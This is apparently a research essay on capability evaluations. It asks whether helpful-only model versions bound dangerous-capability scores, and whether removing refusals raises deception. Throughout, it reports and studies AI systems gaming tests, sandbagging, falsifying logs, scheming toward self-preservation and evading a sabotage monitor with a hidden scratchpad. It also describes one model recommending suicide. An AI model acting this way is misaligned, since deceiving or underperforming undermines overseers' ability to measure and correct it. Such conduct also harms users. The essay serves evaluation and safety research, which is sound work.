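If a score is the compliance rate times the success rate when the model tries, a helpful-only version can lose some skill and still score higher because it tries more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a production model attempts 10% of the tasks in a test and its helpful-only version attempts 98%. The helpful-only version could lose almost nine tenths of its skill and still score higher. If the production model attempts 99% of the tasks, the helpful-only version scores slightly lower even if it loses no skill. The assumption that a helpful-only version will score higher is therefore safer the more of a test the production model refuses.

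The bound is reliable in general only if four conditions hold. Both versions must have the same underlying ability, which removing refusals could damage. The helpful-only version must comply nearly every time and must not sandbag. Testers must also give both versions equally good prompts, tools and time to reason.

Elicitation alone can change a score a great deal. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 through SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. The model completed the harmful side task without being caught in 16% of runs with extended reasoning switched off, 18% with reasoning that the monitor could read, and 46% with a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. A tester who gave the hidden scratchpad to only one of two versions of a model could see a gap of about 30 points that had nothing to do with refusals.

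"Upper bound" can also mean the most that anyone could get out of a model, which is a much stronger claim. A helpful-only model may score higher than the production model and still fall short of what an attacker could achieve with better tools or more training.

### SecureBio's paired scores

SecureBio gave GPT-5 and o3 a set of question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge, running each test ten times. Refusals were rare or absent, so the production versions' scores reflected their knowledge. The table gives the average scores OpenAI published in the GPT-5 system card, with differences in percentage points.

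| Test | GPT-5 | Helpful-only GPT-5 | Difference | o3 | Helpful-only o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | −3.7 | 42.0% | no score | – |
| The same test, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | −5.4 | 44.8% | 40.4% | −4.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | −10.8 | 58.3% | 46.0% | −12.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | +0.2 | 49.2% | 41.1% | −8.1 |
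| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | −1.0 | 44.1% | 47.3% | +3.2 |

The helpful-only version scored lower in seven of the nine comparisons, and for both models the largest gap was on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Every version still scored well above the human expert average of 30.8% on that test. A gap of eleven points would matter more for a model close to a danger threshold, because the helpful-only version could score below the threshold while the production version scored above it.

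SecureBio could not check whether the helpful-only GPT-5 had lost skill on the agent and long-form tests, because the production model refused every prompt in them and so had no score to compare. On four of these tests, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored 0.975, 0.579, 0.15 and 0.825 out of 1, and the helpful-only o3 scored 1.000, 0.493, 0.22 and 0.830. If the helpful-only GPT-5 had lost a fifth of its skill on the second of these tests, as it did on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a version without that loss would have scored about 0.72 instead of 0.58.

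The same problem recurred with a newer model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the launch candidate refused an agent task outright, while a "railfree" (helpful-only) variant set a new record on it. The public summary gives knowledge scores only for the launch candidate, so readers can't tell whether the railfree variant did worse on questions both versions would answer.

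### Why the helpful-only versions scored lower

Chance could explain the smallest gaps but not the largest. Scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 3.3 points, and an average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run. For GPT-5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the gap of 10.8 points is more than eight times its standard error of about 1.3. The gap of 3.7 points on the full virology test is between four and five times its standard error. The gaps of 0.2 and 1.0 points could be due to chance.

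Repeated runs would not reveal a mistake that affected every run. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of open models with their refusals removed, reports two such mistakes in its own experiments, a mismatch in how the researchers had compressed the models' weights and an outdated template for formatting the conversation. Each produced an effect that looked publishable until the researchers traced its cause. SecureBio used OpenAI's API, and nothing published suggests a mistake of this kind, but an outside tester has few ways to rule one out.

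The versions may also come from different points in training. The helpful-only GPT-5 is dated 13 days after the production version, and a model can get worse at particular tasks as training continues. This could explain GPT-5's gaps, but it is less likely to explain both models' gaps, because the difference in dates would have to have had the same effect on o3.

A more direct explanation is that the extra training damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning. Studies that removed refusals from open-weight models in other ways disagree about how much damage this does. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Without their refusals, four scored slightly higher, one scored slightly lower, and the sixth lost 2.1 points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gave four reasoning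 models harder tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The altered models did worse in all but two comparisons, typically by 5–30% in relative terms.

The second group of tests required long reasoning, while the MMLU questions limited answers to four tokens. A slightly damaged model may recall facts as well as before but make more mistakes over twenty steps of reasoning. GPT-5's helpful-only version scored about 20% lower in relative terms on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a loss within the range for the reasoning models. But general damage should have lowered its other scores too, and it lost nothing on molecular biology.

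SecureBio's scoring could magnify a small change in accuracy. Each question on the Virology Capabilities Test has between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. If a question has five statements and a model judges each correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, it gets full credit about 53% of the time. If its accuracy per statement falls to 84%, it gets full credit about 42% of the time. A loss of four percentage points per statement would produce a gap about as large as the biggest one for GPT-5. SecureBio modelled the pathogen and molecular biology tests on the virology test. But World Class Biology asks for free-form answers, and there the helpful-only versions did about as well as the production ones or better.

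A small drop in score after refusals are removed does not necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* reports that models with their refusals removed bet on a favourable market outcome 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals when given identical evidence. One family of models became more confident and the other less. A model that became more willing to accept doubtful statements would lose marks on SecureBio's multiple-response tests even if it knew as much as before.

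The helpful-only version might also have stopped refusing but kept a habit of giving weaker answers on dangerous subjects. That would fit the results of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which both models' scores fell most. According to SecureBio (2026), the test covers subjects that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. But o3's variant also lost eight points on ordinary molecular biology, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Nine comparisons of average scores are too few to show which explanation is true, and more than one may be true.

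### Bounds without a helpful-only model

When a production model refuses only some questions, testers can put limits on its score without testing a helpful-only version. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 on 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how. It reported the ordinary score and a second score that counted every refusal, and every safe-completion that did not fully answer, as a success. By the second method, the smaller model GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1%, above the 80% threshold OpenAI had taken from experts' answers.

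A model's true score lies between its score with refusals counted as wrong and its score with refusals counted as right, provided that the answers it gives are its best. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, it would have got between 50 and 70 right without refusals. A model that refuses all 100 could have got anything from 0 to 100, so tests like SecureBio's agent tasks need a helpful-only model.

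SecureBio used a different correction in its report on GPT-5.5, which doesn't mention a helpful-only version. It removed the refusals and calculated "refusal-corrected" scores from the remaining answers. By this measure, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions. On a set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining answers.

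SecureBio also found that a model can refuse a task and still score points on it. In one of those tasks, GPT-5.5 made a refusal statement in every run but often went on to research a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original task's criteria. A tester who counted only refusals would have overestimated how much protection they gave.

### What carries over to tests of deception

SecureBio's results show that a helpful-only version of a model can score below the production version. They don't show whether removing refusals would raise or lower a deception score, or by how much. SecureBio's tests have answer keys and mostly measure knowledge, while deceiving someone requires keeping a story consistent and responding to their doubts.

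A small loss of ability would hardly affect the results of some deception tests. Apollo's log falsification test, for example, takes so little skill that a drop of a few points in general ability would barely change a rate of 93% or 99%.

Lost ability could matter a great deal in Anthropic's campaign test, where a model has to manage accounts over several simulated weeks and small errors can accumulate. The production models refuse the task, so nobody can measure the loss by comparing the two versions of a model. The helpful-only Opus 5 scored 26 out of 32 in the polarisation scenario. If removing its refusals had lowered its score by a tenth, it would otherwise have scored about 29, slightly above the 28.5 of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic placed in its range of concern. In the voter suppression scenario, the same correction would raise Opus 5 to about 26, still well below Mythos 5.1's 29.5.

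Removing refusals could also raise a persuasion score. The altered models in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* used fewer words that explicitly expressed uncertainty when they criticised their own forecasts, although they predicted the market no better than chance. If this happened in a persuasion test, a variant might sound more confident and persuade more people. A jailbroken production model would still have its cautious style, so the helpful-only score would overstate what it could do.

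A developer could measure any loss of ability by giving the helpful-only model and the original a task that needs the same skills but breaks no rules. For example, both could run an honest publicity campaign for a museum on the simulated platform, with the same account limits and changing instructions. Both should comply, so a gap in their results would reflect skill. MakeMeSay, the codeword game, could serve the same purpose for short conversations. These tests would detect a general loss of planning or fluency, but they would not measure how well a model lies under suspicion.

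Deception tests can also fail to bring out a model's best performance for reasons unrelated to refusals, and the resulting low score can look like a lack of skill. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions so rarely that testing would miss them. It found the model "clearly under-elicited", which undermined its confidence in the results, and it had no replacement test ready.

### How developers look for hidden underperformance

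A model could also be sandbagging. Anthropic worries that a model might recognise a test for a dangerous ability and underperform to avoid the safeguards a high score would trigger. Removing refusals doesn't remove that incentive, so the helpful-only version also needs to be checked for sandbagging.

Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts for Opus 4.6, drawn from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. If it had run a test on a helpful-only model, it sampled only the helpful-only transcripts from that test. A researcher reviewed the grading model's responses when it gave a score above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for seeming concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

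Finding no cases in 1,000 random transcripts suggests a true rate below about 0.3%, but only if the grader would have caught every case. The average rate could also be this low if the model held back on only one subject. Anthropic's second check covered about 200 tasks. If the 1,000 transcripts were spread evenly over a similar number, each task contributed about five.

The second check looked for abilities that faded during training. A model that learned to sandbag halfway through should do worse on the affected tasks afterwards, even if it never wrote down its reasons. Anthropic searched for tasks where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score, which means that a poor result for the earlier one beat a good result for the later one. It found eight:

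| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two in AI research | Scores near the maximum, on tests that models could exploit |
| Three on weapons-related subjects | Later safety-trained snapshots refused, and the helpful-only snapshot scored highly |
| One in hacking | A quirk of the model in shorter contexts |
| Two more on weapons-related subjects | No clear explanation, though probably harmless variation |

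The helpful-only model was useful in the three refusal cases because without one Anthropic could have mistaken a change in willingness for a loss of skill. The last two cases are harder to dismiss, because refusals were very low and Anthropic had investigated them only cursorily. It acknowledged that such a check could "easily" miss subtle sandbagging if the model did not write down its intention.

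For Opus 5, Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts: 500 from biological and chemical tests of a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from hacking tests of the final model, and 150 from AI research tasks with a near-final snapshot. The grader flagged 18. In one of the two weapons-related cases, the model left known limitations out of its final answer, and in the other, its answer used a different set-up from the one it had just described. In the remaining 16, the model found a way to get more points but declined to use it because that would be "gaming" the test. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected its results. None of the transcripts came from the influence-campaign test, where Anthropic also relied on helpful-only scores.

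The 16 cases lowered the model's scores, though few testers would count them as hidden ability. Other models gain points by cheating. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a railfree version, but METR published no separate estimate for the railfree one. If removing refusals also changed how readily a model cheats, its score could rise or fall with no change in skill.

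A year earlier, METR had used an automated monitor to check 789 GPT-5 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. People who read some of the model's reasoning found that it sometimes recognised that METR was testing it and changed its approach to suit the type of test. METR's tests had no rigorous countermeasures. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could undermine such tests, but that GPT-5 was very unlikely to have done so undetected.

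### Recovering an ability that a model hides

Researchers have studied this problem by training models to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Roger (2024) trained models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers know what the models can do with the password, they can test whether a method recovers those skills without it.

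Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task was often enough to bring back the whole skill, and training on one locked skill sometimes unlocked others, even ones with a different password. A few examples are normally not enough to teach a hard skill from scratch, so the quick recovery suggests that the skill was already in the weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this kind of training as a strong way to recover hidden abilities and the most widely adopted one.

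Some methods of detecting deliberate underperformance need no demonstrations. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding random noise to models consistently raised their scores when a prompt had told them to underperform. This makes adding noise an easy check, since it should usually lower the scores of a model that isn't deliberately underperforming.

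A tester could use the same methods to find out why the helpful-only GPT-5 scored lower. The tester could train both versions on a few correct answers from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and then give them new questions. If the helpful-only version quickly caught up, it had probably been holding back or judging statements differently. If it stayed ten points behind, it had more likely lost the knowledge.

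Success with password-locked models is only moderate evidence about real sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that these models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or its reasoning during the test. That study used only ten specially built models and one team searching for the sandbaggers, too few to estimate how often detection works. The team tried several of its promising techniques only after learning which models were sandbagging.

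These methods are hard to apply to deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used tests with clear correct answers and notes that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended tasks. Roger found that training may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people demonstrating it. No one knows what the most effective month-long deception looks like, so developers have no correct answers to train on, as they would for a chemistry test. They could train a model on the best campaigns by people or earlier models, but a stronger model's full skill might still stay hidden.

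### Taking the highest score

Any version of a model can underperform for its own reasons, so a cautious developer tests several and takes the highest score on each test. A model can fail a task it is able to do, so apart from luck and cheating, each version's score is a lower limit on what somebody could get from that line of models. The highest score is therefore the closest to the truth. Anthropic followed this rule for many of its dangerous-capability results for Opus 4.6.

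For GPT-5, the rule would use the production version's score on four of SecureBio's five knowledge tests. It would use the helpful-only version's score on the fifth, where that version scored 0.2 points higher, and on every agent test. A tester with only one of the versions would have underestimated the model on some tests.

Taking the highest score among several versions of a model exaggerates ability when scores are noisy, because the highest score is often a lucky one. If five equally skilled versions each take a test once, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will on average be about 3.5 points too high. If each version takes the test ten times and its scores are averaged, the excess shrinks to about one point. A developer that tests ten snapshots of its new model after testing three of the old one will also find a small improvement where there is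 none. These errors make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than making it look less dangerous.

Underestimating ability is the more serious error. The rule helps only if at least one version shows the ability, and versions of the same model share most of their training. If that training taught them all to hold back on a task, or if the tester gave them all the same poor prompt, even the highest score will be too low. Where good demonstrations of the task exist, the tester can reduce this risk by including a version trained on them.

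## Whether removing refusals makes a model more willing to deceive

In tests by Apollo Research, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 deceived in about 28% of runs and the production version in about 2.5%. Most of the gap came from a difference in willingness rather than skill, and three explanations for that difference are plausible. Safety training may have suppressed a tendency to deceive that GPT-5 already had. Training the helpful-only version to comply may have created the tendency. Or the helpful-only version may have no tendency to deceive and simply use whatever means the goal in its prompt seems to require.

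If safety training was suppressing a tendency to deceive, the 28% is a warning about what GPT-5 might do if that training failed. If training the model to comply created that tendency, the figure describes a model OpenAI never released. If the model was following its prompt, the figure depends largely on the goals Apollo wrote.

### The case for a suppressed tendency

The two versions of GPT-5 probably share most of their training. Both learned from text in which people lie when it benefits them, and both then learned useful skills from graders that reward success. A flawed grader can reward work that only appears successful, and a model that learns to fool it may become deceptive in other situations.

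Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared two copies of an OpenAI model from the o3-mini family. Both trained on the same programming tasks, but one had a weak grader that didn't notice when the model tampered with the tests of its code. By the end of training, that copy cheated about 80% of the time. It also became more likely to give confident answers to questions that needed tools it couldn't use, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of an objective. Honesty training added later to such a model would suppress a tendency that earlier training had produced, and a version without the honesty training would still show it.

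GPT-5 fits this account in one respect, because its production version still falsified some measurements in Apollo's tests. Safety training had evidently not removed the tendency completely.

### The case for a tendency that compliance training produced

A developer who rewards a model for answering every request gives it many examples of an assistant that ignores harm. The model may generalize from these examples more broadly than the developer intended.

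Wang and colleagues found that a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, offered harmful material unasked. OpenAI had filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the model's training data, then trained it against a reward model to answer every query, including requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. The resulting model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their lives. The researchers hadn't known about this behaviour and attributed it to the helpful-only training.

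Editing refusals out of an open-weight model can also have side effects. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a draft by one independent researcher, some altered models became more optimistic about the stock market, on a task that the originals had never refused in 10,800 decisions. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that removing refusals changed scores on three general benchmarks by at most one point but lowered the score by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Neither study measured lying, since a model can be wrong or too optimistic without trying to mislead anyone.

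Compliance training doesn't always change a model's character this much, judging by Anthropic's audit of the helpful-only Mythos 5.

### Rewarding o3-mini for bad answers

The most detailed evidence on how narrow training changes a model's character comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in many other situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

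In those experiments the model learned by copying written answers. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score. They used the ordinary o3-mini and a helpful-only version, which had similar training but without any safety data. Each model trained on 6,000 prompts in one subject (code, health, law or car maintenance). OpenAI's o1 gave higher scores to less accurate advice or less secure code. In control runs, it gave higher scores to accurate advice and secure code.

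The researchers asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated the answers for malice from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score was the share rated 4 or 5. They replaced refusals, nonsense and absurd answers with new attempts, so a helpful-only model couldn't score higher just because it refused less often.

Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% before this training. The models that o1 rewarded for bad answers became misaligned in many of the subjects, and the effect was substantially stronger in the helpful-only version. The models it rewarded for good answers never became misaligned.

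The comparison has two weaknesses. The ordinary o3-mini never learned to earn a high reward for bad health advice, so its score of zero in that subject is weak evidence that it resists misalignment. In the other subjects, the researchers used the last snapshot of each model before it became too incoherent, so the two versions may have had different amounts of training.

### Why the helpful-only version changed more

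Training GPT-4o to copy bad answers made its helpful-only and safety-trained versions misaligned to about the same degree. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, because that training can only strengthen answers the model already produces.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model writes a recklessly harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the helpful-only version once in 50. Over 6,000 attempts, the grader could reward about 6 such answers from the ordinary model and 120 from the helpful-only one. When the researchers supply the bad answers themselves, the number is the same for both versions. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers offered it only as a hypothesis and did not test it.

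If this is right, safety training makes a model harder to corrupt by later reinforcement learning. But before the reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version behaved no worse on this measure.

Further training can also magnify a helpful-only model's existing faults. When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless answers written by people, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original, mostly because it gave more of the same kinds of bad answer. A tester who trains a helpful-only model further to bring out its skills could therefore accidentally make it more prone to harmful behavior.

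### Personas inside the model

The researchers then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better.

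The researchers had trained the tool on GPT-4o before it became an assistant, so the feature probably came from the text the model first learned to predict. This makes it harder to distinguish releasing an old tendency from creating a new one, since later training may strengthen one of many characters that a model has already learned to imitate. But any model trained on a large amount of fiction and news would have learned to imitate villains, so this ability is weak evidence that a production model is inclined to act like one.

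OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes asking what kind of person would excel at a training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who excels at giving bad advice may be malicious, while someone who excels at compliance training may just be an obliging employee with few scruples, who would lie for an employer but has no wish to lie otherwise.

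In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the features that became less active after models were trained on bad advice. Several of these features were related to answering questions and giving advice. The one that weakened most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", was especially active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

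Weakening the assistant features in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive bad behaviour, while the assistant features protect against it. If deception works the same way, removing a protective influence wouldn't be enough to make a model deceive, which counts against the simplest version of the suppression account. But the follow-up did not test deception, and it used copies of GPT-4o trained on bad advice instead of helpful-only models. A developer could check whether compliance training weakens the assistant persona by comparing the assistant features in the production and helpful-only versions of a model.

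### What training on bad answers leaves open

Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for giving wrong advice, whereas a developer making a helpful-only model normally wants accurate answers to requests that the production model would refuse. A correct answer about a dangerous chemical may harm the public, but it doesn't mislead the person who asked.

The helpful-only models' scores before they were trained on any bad answers are better evidence about compliance training. The helpful-only o3-mini scored 0% and the helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7%. OpenAI made the o3-mini version by leaving out the safety data, and the model still refused some prompts. It made the GPT-4o version by leaving out refusals and rewarding the model for answering everything. The difference is consistent with the reward for compliance having raised the score, but the two models are too different for the comparison to establish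 this.

A score of 0% doesn't show that the helpful-only o3-mini was honest. The copy of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the 44 questions, though it had become more deceptive on other tests. Wang and colleagues published no results from those other tests for the helpful-only models as they were before bad-answer training.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) measured lying, but in models trained on antisocial traits such as narcissism. The average number of deceptive lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44, less than one standard deviation. This result shows that narrow training can make models lie more, but compliance training has a different aim. A direct experiment would train a model to comply, rewarding only accurate answers, and then give it and the original model the same tests of unrequested deception.

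### Following the goal in the prompt

A helpful-only model that has learned to follow instructions may treat any stated goal as an order, even if the prompt words it mildly. It could then deceive to reach that goal without having a suppressed tendency to deceive or a malicious character.

Apollo's results partly support this, because the helpful-only GPT-5 lied in almost every run under either wording of the goal. Apollo published no version of the test without a goal, so the results don't show how often the model would have lied without one.

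The stronger wording raised the helpful-only version's rate from 93% to 99% and the production version's from 3% to 21%. Because the helpful-only version had little room to rise, odds (the number of lies for each honest report) are a fairer comparison. The stronger wording raised the odds about sevenfold for both versions, though the helpful-only version's increase could be anywhere from about fivefold to sixteenfold because Apollo rounded its percentages. The two versions may therefore be about equally sensitive to the wording of a goal and differ mainly in how often they lie under either wording. This fits poorly with the goal-following account, unless the helpful-only version already treated the weak wording as an order.

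In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a harmless job with tools, and in some versions added a long-term goal such as self-preservation. Four released models schemed in 74–81% of runs with the goal, and in 22–32% of runs without the goal or any other added pressure.

These rates don't apply directly to helpful-only models or to the newest models, since the researchers tested models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a goal and a hint, which probably inflated the rates. The automated judge adds some doubt about the lower figures. Compared with human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and it missed no scheming. This is possible only if it flagged every run in the comparison as scheming, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judge can recognise an honest run.

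### Tests that would separate the explanations

Removing the goal from Apollo's log falsification test would not be enough to distinguish the three explanations. A model without a goal would have little reason to lie, so all three predict a low rate of lying. A better test would keep a reason to lie but make clear that the operator wants the truth. Another would give the model a reason to lie that serves the model and not its operator, such as a file suggesting that an honest reading would lead to its replacement.

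The table gives the results that each explanation would predict for a helpful-only model.

| Test | Safety training was suppressing deception | Compliance training produced it | The model follows its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a copy saved before any safety or compliance training | The copy also deceives often | The copy deceives much less | Depends on how closely the copy follows goals |
| Keep the goal, but tell the model to report accurately even if the goal fails | Some deception remains | Some deception remains | Deception nearly disappears |
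| Remove the goal, but leave the model a reason of its own to lie | Some deception remains | Some deception remains | Deception nearly disappears |
| Compare which conditions raise deception most in the two versions | Same order, with higher rates | The order may change | A stated goal has by far the largest effect |

The comparison of conditions borrows from *DecepEval*, in which some closely related models responded alike. Ranking the conditions by how much deception they caused gave the same order for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 responded similarly throughout. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more susceptible to opportunity and conflict than the other Claude models, so even a production model and its helpful-only variant might differ for reasons unrelated to refusals.

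OpenAI's test with missing images would be a poor way to tell obedience from a general tendency to deceive, because a model that had learned to answer every question might describe an image it never received.

The explanations can also be true together. Compliance training could make a model follow goals more closely while the loss of honesty training removes a reason not to lie. To estimate the size of each effect, a developer would need several of these tests, not one overall rate. *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that reporting a single behavioural number for scheming is unsafe, partly because people find some problems only by reading the transcripts.

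### Which findings carry over to the production model

Under either explanation, GPT-5's low deception rate depends on its later training and is not a fixed property of every model built from the same early model. Developers should therefore measure deception again after any substantial further training. The OpenAI experiments support this advice, since a small amount of training can change a model's propensities in either direction. In one experiment, 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again.

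Apollo directly observed that a strongly worded goal also increases deception in the production version. The size of that increase has to be measured on the production model too.

The 28% and 93% rates don't estimate how often GPT-5 deceives or show that it has a hidden wish to. Before treating them as evidence of a suppressed tendency, a developer would have to rule out that compliance training or obedience to the prompt produced them. Rankings of helpful-only models are just as unreliable. One company's model could deceive more often than another's because the two companies removed refusals differently, and their production models might rank the other way round.

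A low rate of deception in a helpful-only model is only partly reassuring about the production version, which may have reasons to deceive that the helpful-only model lacks. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues studied one example, in which models give fake answers to harmful requests.
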